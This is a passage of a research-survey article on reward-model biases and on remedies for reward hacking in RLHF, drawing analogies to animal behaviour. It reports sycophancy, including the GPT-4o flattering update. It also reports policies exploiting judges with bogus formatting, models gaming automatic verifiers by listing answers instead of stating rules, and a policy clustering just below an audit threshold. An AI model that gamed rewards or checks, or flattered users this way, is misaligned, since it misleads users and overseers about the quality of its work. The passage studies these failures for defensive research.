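The smallest addition was at most about 100 pairs. The reward model scored lists higher than plain text only when its training data contrasted the two, and otherwise scored them about the same. This is good evidence that the bias depends on the contrasts in training, as peak shift does in pigeons.

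The reward model still preferred bold type in 57.5% of the 200 pairs. Chance alone would produce a preference at least that strong in about one experiment in 25, so the result may be due to chance. If the preference is real, it is a hidden one, since the reward model's training included no bold type. It could come from the language model it was built on, which already used a lot of bold type in its answers.

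Each feature in these tests was either present or absent. Zhang and colleagues did not try an answer with every word in bold. They therefore found the equivalent of a sign stimulus but did not test for a supernormal one.

### Agreement and confidence

Sycophancy is the tendency of an AI system to seek approval in unwanted ways, such as agreeing with a user who is wrong. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for its source in 15,000 pairs of answers from which people had chosen the one they preferred. GPT-4 rated each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of those choices, though no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than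 about six percentage points.

"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" (2023) used 266 common misconceptions to test the reward model with which Anthropic had trained Claude 2. The reward model scored an answer that agreed with the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. It preferred the agreeing answer less often when the correction included an explanation, but still did so 45% of the time for the hardest misconceptions. Crowd-workers also usually preferred the explained correction, but they became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder.

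The 95% overstates the effect of agreement alone. Sharma and colleagues picked each agreeing answer from 4,096 candidates because a related reward model scored it highly, while people wrote the bare corrections without any such selection. The agreeing answers were therefore also more persuasive.

Fein and colleagues ran a cleaner test on newer models. They used only questions that a reward model answered correctly when the user expressed no opinion, then added a suggestion from the user:

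| Reward model | Sided with a user who was wrong | Sided with a user who was right |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (the older model) | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |

The ideal figures are 0% and 100%. Even the best of these models changed a correct judgement in about a quarter of cases because the user suggested something else.

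The same reward models penalised doubt. When Fein and colleagues began correct answers by admitting uncertainty, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. Given two incorrect answers, every model scored the one stated without hesitation higher. Quantified uncertainty may have the opposite effect. *RewardExplainer* (2026), which examined 50 pairs scored by one reward model, lists it among features that may raise scores, along with needless elaboration and prestigious wording.

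Excessive agreement has also appeared in a released product. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in late April 2025 and began withdrawing on 28 April. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. Its training had included an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company released the update because users in a small trial liked it, although some expert testers felt that it was slightly off.

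In this case, the people who rated the answers were also the ones being flattered, whereas Sharma's crowd-workers were reading replies to somebody else's misconception. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, criticise sycophancy research for not evaluating how people perceive sycophantic answers. OpenAI's account is useful here, but it describes a case where several things changed at once, and it doesn't give the effect of agreement on the reward.

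Sycophancy may not come only from reward models. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) compared 13 versions of open models from different stages of training. Models that had only learned to predict text rarely dropped a stated answer when the user objected, but every version with further training did. Further training includes imitating good answers as well as learning from preferences, so the comparison can't show that the reward model is the cause.

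### Single words

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) gave ten open reward models the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. The vocabularies ranged from about 128,000 to 256,000 tokens. Scoring them all identifies each model's highest-scoring one-token answer, which a gradient-based search may miss. Ethologists cannot search as thoroughly, because they cannot show a gull every possible egg.

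The smallest model gave its high scores mostly to sensible words such as "love", "hope" and "wonder". Capitalizing words, a natural way to exaggerate them, had no consistent effect. It raised the score of "love" from 4.34 to 4.56 but lowered that of "wonder" from 4.09 to 4.03.

Common words tended to score higher than rare ones, partly because positive words are more common in English. After Christian and colleagues allowed for this, the effect was still significant in five of the ten models. When they asked for the worst thing ever, the effect was stronger and appeared in eight models. They suspect that the preference comes from the language model on which each reward model is built, since that model learned to predict frequent words. Their history similarly biased Phelps and Ryan's frog networks.

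Christian and colleagues compared the reward models' scores with rankings from a website where 12,515 users had made 1.8 million choices between things, people and concepts. The models' scores correlated more closely with each other (average rank correlation 0.55) than with the users' rankings (0.29), so the models differed from these users in similar ways. For example, the users ranked the universe first, while the models ranked it 320th on average. More worryingly, the users ranked "Black people" about 200th out of some 7,500 items and the models about 6,600th, possibly because training against harmful answers had lowered the scores of words that often appear in them. Some of the difference may come from the task, since the users saw pictures and chose between pairs. The users were also not a representative sample.

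Longer answers are too numerous to test exhaustively, so Christian and colleagues searched for high-scoring ones. Many of those they found were ungrammatical and full of emojis. They call these answers "superstimuli", by analogy with the optimised images used to study vision networks. It isn't obvious what the answers exaggerate, so they are more like the unrecognisable images that fool classifiers than like a giant egg.

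A reward that favored particular words has also changed the answers users see. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a growing number of goblins and gremlins in ChatGPT's metaphors to a reward meant to encourage a "nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, this reward gave higher scores to answers that mentioned the creatures than to other answers to the same problem. The nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as the rest. The habit also spread to responses without that personality. OpenAI does not say whether the preference began with raters or with a model, or whether mentioning more goblins raised the score further.

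### Judges and rubrics

Language models prompted to act as judges are also biased. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested prompted judges and reward models for up to 12 biases and found that even strong ones, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were highly susceptible to several. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) cites an experiment in which model judges penalised expressions of uncertainty and people did not.

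Rubrics can also favor longer answers, even though the grader checks for specific content, because most rubrics reward an answer for what it includes. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a study in which criteria requiring something to be present carried 90.2% of the weight. Among answers to the same prompt, longer ones met more of these criteria but did no better on criteria requiring something to be absent. So answers grew longer in training, even without a reward model trained on preferences.

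The tests that developers use to choose a reward model can contain the same cues. *UNMASK* (2026) searched RewardBench 2, a leading benchmark, for superficial features that predict which answer is marked as better. In one part of the benchmark, length and formatting were strongly associated with the rejected answers, so a reward model could raise its score there just by penalising length and formatting. In another part, a teacherly opening phrase predicted the preferred answer to mathematics questions better than correctness did.

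### The rater's bias and the model's

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues tested people, reward models and prompted model judges on the same pairs of answers. GPT-4o rewrote answers to make them longer, more list-like, more technical, more flattering or vaguer. It then rewrote them again without the added feature, so that both versions in each pair were GPT-4o rewrites. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, as did four reward models and three prompted model judges.

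The biases had different sources. Reward models chose lists about as often as people did, which suggests they had copied people's preference. People chose flattering answers about 50% of the time, reward models slightly less often, and the prompted judges about 75% to 85% of the time. Reward models favoured jargon and vagueness much more than people did.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also examined 2,500 examples from the data on which the four reward models had been trained. When only one of two answers contained jargon, it had won 54.4% of the time. For lists the figure was 65.5%. A reward model can turn such a slight preference into a consistent one without making any mistake. Suppose it learns only that the answer with jargon wins 54.4% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, it gives that answer a lead of

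log(0.544 / 0.456) ≈ 0.18

If raters weakly prefer jargon, a reward model that copies their preference exactly will still give the answer with jargon the higher score in every pair, and best-of-N sampling will choose jargon whenever it is available. Bharadwaj and colleagues counted how often the score was higher, which makes an exact copy of a weak preference look like a strong bias. Converting the difference in scores back into a probability would give a fairer comparison with people.

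This effect can strengthen a preference but can't reverse it. Averaged over the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people, so people slightly disfavored the features that raised the model's scores. One explanation for the reversal is that jargon often accompanied expertise in the training data, and the rewriting separated the two. The reward model would then be responding to a cue that was useful in training, much as a robin responds to a tuft of red feathers.

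The rate of disagreement is less informative. The reward models and judges disagreed with the majority of raters on 39.4% of pairs overall, but where people are evenly split, as they were on flattery, any model or judge will disagree with them about half the time. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses a sharper test. It keeps only pairs in which a person rejected an answer that was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and had at least as much formatting. A reward model that had only learned to favour length and formatting would get these pairs wrong.

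### Do the cues add?

The statistical model that Sharma and colleagues fitted to people's choices adds up cues, as in Seitz's rule of cue summation, and converts the sum into a probability. It predicted 71.3% of choices in new pairs, while a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data predicted about 72%. Simple addition therefore predicts these raters' choices nearly as well as a large network does, at least for ordinary answers. But the features recorded only which answer had more of a given quality, not how much more, so the result can't show whether the effect of each feature levels off.

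Fein and colleagues provide indirect evidence about the reward models themselves. They reduced the effects of length, hedging and answer position by removing a single direction for each from the network's last internal layer. The score is a weighted sum of that layer's values, so when cues correspond to separate directions, their effects should roughly add. Agreement with the user could not be removed this way without also losing useful information about when the user was right.

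A rubric adds up points for separate criteria, and an answer can meet each criterion only once. The score stops rising once the answer has met them all, whereas a reward model's score has no fixed ceiling. Zhang and colleagues trained one reward model to favour both bold type and lists, and it preferred each about as strongly as models trained to favour only that feature. They did not report whether an answer with both features gained the sum of the two effects.

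### A cue-by-cue test

None of these studies varied one cue in several steps with the content fixed, or crossed two cues to see whether their effects add. Such experiments would not be difficult. A reward model gives the same text the same score each time, so repeated tests don't weaken its response to a cue, whereas Tinbergen thought his chicks had tired of red.

An experimenter could write a 100-word answer to each of 200 questions in which the user expresses an opinion, then pad each answer to 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 words without adding any facts. Adding a sentence that agrees with the user's opinion to a copy of each answer would make ten versions per question. If almost no answer in the training data exceeded 800 words, the experimenter could use the 1,600-word answers to see whether the reward model's score rises, peaks or flattens outside the usual training range.

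To test whether the two cues add, the experimenter would calculate

interaction = r(both) − r(padding only) − r(agreement only) + r(neither)

where *r* is the score. In an invented example, padding raises the score by 0.6 and agreement raises it by 0.5. If both together raise it by 1.1, the interaction is zero and the cues add. A rise of only 0.8 would mean that each cue counts for less when the other is present, and a rise of 1.6 that they reinforce each other.

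People would compare each of the other nine versions with the plain one. Three judgements per pair would make 5,400 judgements, which would cost $5,400 at the $1 per judgement that Bharadwaj and colleagues paid. The log odds that people choose a version are on the same scale as a Bradley–Terry score, so the difference between the people's curve and the model's would be the bias the model added. Some of the raters should hold the opinion in the question, because people who don't hold it may respond differently to flattery.

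Another measure would follow Baerends and Drent, who used egg size as a scale for other features. An experimenter could add factual errors to a padded answer until it scored the same as the unpadded one. The number of errors added would measure the effect of padding, and would be comparable across reward models and easier to interpret than a difference in scores.

The last step would be to vary the training data, as Zhang and colleagues did with lists. The same reward model would be trained separately on data in which longer answers usually win, data in which shorter answers usually win, and data in which length makes no difference. If the bias comes from the contrast between winning and losing answers, padding an answer should raise its score in the first model, lower it in the second and leave it unchanged in the third. If the third model still scores padded answers higher, the bias probably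 comes from the underlying language model or from another feature that varies with length.

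## Attempts to make reward models harder to exploit, 2020 to 2026

A reward model can go wrong because its score has no upper limit, nobody has checked how it scores unusual answers, it relies on a few simple cues, or those cues don't always match what people want. Engineers have tried separate remedies for each weakness.

### Bounded rewards

If a score has no ceiling, a more extreme answer can always earn more. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, replace the raw score with a reward that levels off. They compare the score r of each answer with the score r_ref of an answer that the original policy gave to the same prompt:

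reward = 1 / (1 + e^−(r − r_ref))

The reward is the Bradley–Terry probability that a judge would prefer the new answer to the reference answer. A lead of 3 in reward-model score gives a reward of 0.95, and a lead of 6 gives 0.998. Doubling the lead adds less than 0.05, so training pushes the policy only weakly towards answers with the larger lead.

A ceiling also limits the effect of the rare, enormous errors that Kwa and colleagues studied. In the earlier example, a policy raised its average score by about 1 because it gave a wildly overrated answer once in 1,000 times. If no reward can exceed 1, the same behavior raises the average by at most 0.001.

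Fu and colleagues trained a model with two billion parameters on several versions of the reward. Another language model then compared its answers with those of the original policy. The table gives the win rate, adjusted for length, and the average length of the answers relative to the original policy's:

| Reward used in training | Win rate | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% | 2.2 times |
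| Score clipped to within one standard deviation of the average | 0% | 3.4 times |
| Score rescaled between the lowest and highest so far | 67.0% | 1.3 times |
| Probability of beating the reference answer | 70.8% | 1.3 times |

Clipping also limits the reward, but it failed completely, perhaps because the average rises with the policy's scores and raises the limit.

The bounded reward doesn't correct the reward model's errors. With one reference answer per prompt, the answer with the highest raw score still earns the highest reward, so best-of-N sampling would pick the same answer as before. Fu and colleagues found that the policy stayed good for longer during training, which makes it easier to stop in time, but that its best version was hardly better than with the raw score. One of the four models they tested showed no collapse even with the raw score.

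Reed warblers may have a similar limit on their response to a single chick, which a cuckoo chick gets around by sounding like several. A model can also get around a limit on each answer's reward by using a trick that raises the reward slightly on every prompt.

### Staying close to the starting policy

The distance penalty is older. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) already subtracts an amount that grows as the policy π moves away from the original policy π₀:

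reward = r(y) − β log(π(y) / π₀(y))

If the new policy gives an answer 20 times as often as the original did, and β is 0.1, the answer loses about 0.3 points.

In the experiment that used a gold model in place of human judges, Gao and colleagues found that the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. True value depended on how far the policy had moved, with or without the penalty. They warned that this might depend on their settings, and later results are more favourable to the penalty. When Fu and colleagues made the penalty ten times as strong, the reward model's scores fell but the win rate rose.

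In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained policies of one to two billion parameters, using two larger reward models in place of people. Under an ordinary penalty, true value levelled off and hardly fell, but 41% to 66% of the final gain in score had no matching gain in true value.

The distance penalty discourages good changes as much as bad ones. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, therefore penalise steepness instead, steering training away from places where a small change in the policy's weights would change the reward a lot. They reason that nearly identical answers should have similar true value, so a sharp peak in the reward is probably a mistake.

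In one test, a small language model with access to the correct answers judged a policy during training on school mathematics. The policy's accuracy started at 37.5% and ended at 1.9% with no penalty, 55.5% with a distance penalty and 67.8% with the steepness penalty. In unpenalised runs, policies exploited the judge by adding extra brackets and invented formatting tags.

Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favour a broad region where the score is wrong. They saw no example of this, but a score that rises smoothly with length over a wide range might be one.

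The closest parallel in animals to a distance penalty is the harm an exaggerated trait does to its bearer, such as the danger a long tail brings. That danger can stop tails from growing longer without making females any better at choosing mates, and a distance penalty likewise leaves the reward model's errors in place. The two are otherwise different, because a long tail is itself dangerous, whereas the penalty applies to any change, harmful or not.

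### Fresh judgements

A reward model trained only on the original policy's answers has no data on the answers a trained policy will give. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes a remedy in which people compare answers from the current policy, engineers retrain the reward model on those comparisons, and the cycle repeats.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds of this training on a small policy, with a gold model in place of people. With the first round's reward model, true value fell sharply and became negative once the policy had moved far enough from its starting point. By the fourth round, true value stayed positive at the same distances. Gains were small after three rounds, though, and some overoptimisation remained with every method they tested.

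The best results came from keeping the judgements from every round and starting each round from the original policy. Policies that continued from the previous round could not recover after overoptimising again in the second round.

Birds that host brood parasites are a close animal counterpart. Grey bushchats became stricter about eggs after rejecting a foreign one, and host defences also evolve over generations, though they still lag behind the parasites. A reward model lags too, since it stays fixed while the policy trains against it. But unlike hosts, which cannot undo what cuckoos have evolved, engineers can return the policy to its starting point.

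Judges can also check answers during a round. Wang and colleagues audited a random share of the policy's answers. They gave each audited answer the stand-in judges' score and subtracted a penalty if the reward model had overrated it by too much. They made the penalty larger when audits were rarer, so that the expected penalty stayed constant.

Frequent, mild audits worked better than rare, severe ones. The final policy beat its starting version in 71.4% of comparisons when 20% of answers were audited, 67.2% when 2% were audited, and 66.6% when none were. Very large fines made training erratic, which may explain part of the difference. Auditing 20% meant checking about 61,000 answers in one run, which would be expensive with human judges.

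Audits of answers on which two reward models disagreed did slightly better still, at 73.1%. But the policy produced about 3.7% more answers than expected with disagreement just below the level that triggered an audit. This excess could be chance, but if it is real, the policy was behaving like a parasite whose begging stays just below the strength at which hosts reject it.

### Searching for answers that fool the model

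Adversarial training looks for the reward model's mistakes before a policy finds them. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a separate policy to write answers that one reward model scores highly and a second scores very low. If r₁ and r₂ are the two scores, this policy earns

r₁ − λr₂

as long as r₁ is above the average for an ordinary answer. The weight λ is usually greater than 1, which favours answers that the second model considers bad.

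The method fooled three of the best reward models then available. For each model, human judges confirmed between 79% and 100% of the attacks they checked. One model gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation, none of which exaggerates anything people like.

Bukharin and colleagues then added about 1,000 of these answers to the training data, each paired with an ordinary answer marked as better. Ordinary training data lack examples in which such answers lose. After two rounds, the same kind of attack no longer worked, and policies could train for two to three times as many steps before their answers got worse. The best policy improved only slightly, and the method required three times as much computation. Adding more than about 1,000 examples made the results worse, perhaps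 because the examples were too alike.

The method misses any mistake that both reward models make. A model that resists one kind of attack may also still be vulnerable to others, as the retrained digit classifiers showed.

In a pigeon experiment, the equivalent would be adding an unrewarded colour on the far side of S+, where the bird's response had shifted. This should move the peak back, but peak shift suggests that the peak could move too far, as apparently happened with length in some newer reward models.

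### Ensembles

A single reward model may overrate an answer because of a quirk that others don't share. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They tried rewarding the policy with the average score, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty when the models disagree. Taking the lowest score works as long as at least one model doesn't overrate the answer.

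A gold model labelled the training pairs, and the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. In best-of-N sampling with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, both cautious methods prevented overoptimisation and raised final true value by up to about 75% over a single model. In reinforcement learning, the methods also needed a small distance penalty to prevent overoptimisation. A single model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which reduced quality considerably.

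Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, got less encouraging results with preferences from real people. Ensembles helped most when each member was built from a separately pretrained language model. In a summarisation test, answers chosen by such an ensemble beat the original policy's 90% of the time, compared with 85.3% for a single model. But policies trained against ensembles changed their answers in ways that every member rewarded. The share of answers containing lists rose from about 8% in the training data to roughly 50% in one task, and summaries doubled in length in another.

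Simple arithmetic shows why more members wouldn't help. If each model's error consists of a shared part with variance s² and an independent part with variance e², the average of k models has an error variance of

s² + e²/k

If the error that all the models share and the independent error in each model both have a variance of 1, a single model has a total error variance of 2. Averaging five models reduces it to 1.2, but no number of models can bring it below 1. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) reaches the same conclusion formally, showing that an ensemble whose members share a bias converges on the policy that suits that bias.

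Disagreement between models can also be a poor guide to quality. Bukharin and colleagues found that disagreement correlated strongly with lower quality for adversarial answers (−0.70) but hardly at all for ordinary ones (−0.05), so penalising it may mostly add noise when answers are ordinary.

Even reward models from different developers may not differ enough for combining them to prevent exploitation. Wang and colleagues rewarded a policy with the lower of two scores, one from a model built on Qwen and one from a model built on Llama. Training with the Qwen model alone had encouraged policies to invent details about things that don't exist, while training with the Llama model alone had encouraged them to avoid factual questions. The policy trained with both gave long answers that beat the starting policy's answers only 61.4% of the time, a lower rate than with no remedy.

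A host that checks several features of an egg only loosely resembles an ensemble of reward models. A robin that checks an egg's colour, spots and size is one detector using several cues, whereas an ensemble is more like five robins judging the same egg. If the egg is much bluer than their own, all five will probably accept it. A second check helps more if it uses different evidence, as when reed warblers desert a cuckoo because of how long they have cared for the nest.

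### Removing length and format

Engineers who know which cue a reward model overvalues can try to remove its effect on the reward. *ODIN* (2024) describes a reward model with two outputs, one trained to correlate with an answer's length and the other trained not to. The policy is trained only on the second. In the original experiments, this almost eliminated the correlation between reward and length, and it improved the policy.

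In the evaluation by Fu and colleagues, a policy trained with the method that removes the linear correlation between answer length and reward score wrote answers four times as long as the original policy's and won none of the comparisons. One possible reason is that the method removes only a linear relationship. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) finds that the effect of length on the score is curved, and a curved effect can remain when the correlation is zero.

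A cruder method is to subtract points for length. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, a length penalty kept answers near their original length but lowered the win rate from 66.6% to 60.4%. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that a length correction did not reduce overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

A more general approach changes the training pairs. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses a language model to write pairs of answers that differ mainly in one quality that matters. It also takes two answers to one question, attaches them to an unrelated question and labels the pair a tie. Neither answer helps with the new question, so the reward model learns that their other differences shouldn't affect the score.

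*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) separates relevant from irrelevant information inside the reward model. The model's average reward for mathematics answers barely changed with answer length, and adding sycophantic phrases to the test answers lowered its accuracy by less than two percentage points.

Training contrasts also determine how much weight animals give a cue. Pigeons whose training gave them no reason to attend to pitch later pecked equally at every pitch, and the neutral pairs are meant to produce the same flat response to style in reward models. But an experimenter controls everything a pigeon hears during training, whereas a written answer has countless features, and engineers can flatten the response only to the features that their pairs vary.

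### Checking the outcome

The remedies described so far still depend on how good an answer looks to a judge. For mathematics and programming, a program can instead compare the final answer with a known one or run the code against tests. Using these checks as the reward has become the main way of training models to reason, according to *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026).

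In one study, models had to solve puzzles by finding a general rule, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". The checking program accepted any answer that gave the right direction for every train in the puzzle, so some models passed by listing each train's direction instead of stating a rule. GPT-5 and Olmo 3, both trained with automatic checks, did this, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, trained without them, did not. The models also differ in other ways, so this comparison alone can't prove that training with automatic checks caused the behavior.

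An incomplete check can also stop a policy from learning. In an experiment from *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), the correct answer has twelve digits, but the program checks only the last two. The training algorithm compares several answers to the same prompt and favours those with higher rewards. Once every answer ends in the right two digits, all the rewards are equal, so they provide no signal for correcting the other ten.

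The after-effects of a meal correct an animal's taste for a flavour, much as tests provide a check on code. They are a good measure of the energy in the food, but not of whether the animal needs it. Similarly, code can pass every test and still not do what its user needs.

Some developers add a reward model or a prompted judge to check whether an answer follows the intent of an instruction as well as its wording. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) notes that this takes extra memory and computing time and can bring back the weaknesses that automatic checks avoid.

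Engineers can also test the checking program itself. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes giving it a wide range of faulty answers before training starts to see which ones it accepts. A program that runs only the tests a model can see, or that treats printed text as proof of success, may reward code that doesn't work. Finding such faults before training takes much less work than retraining a policy, but this method finds only the faults that the chosen answers trigger.
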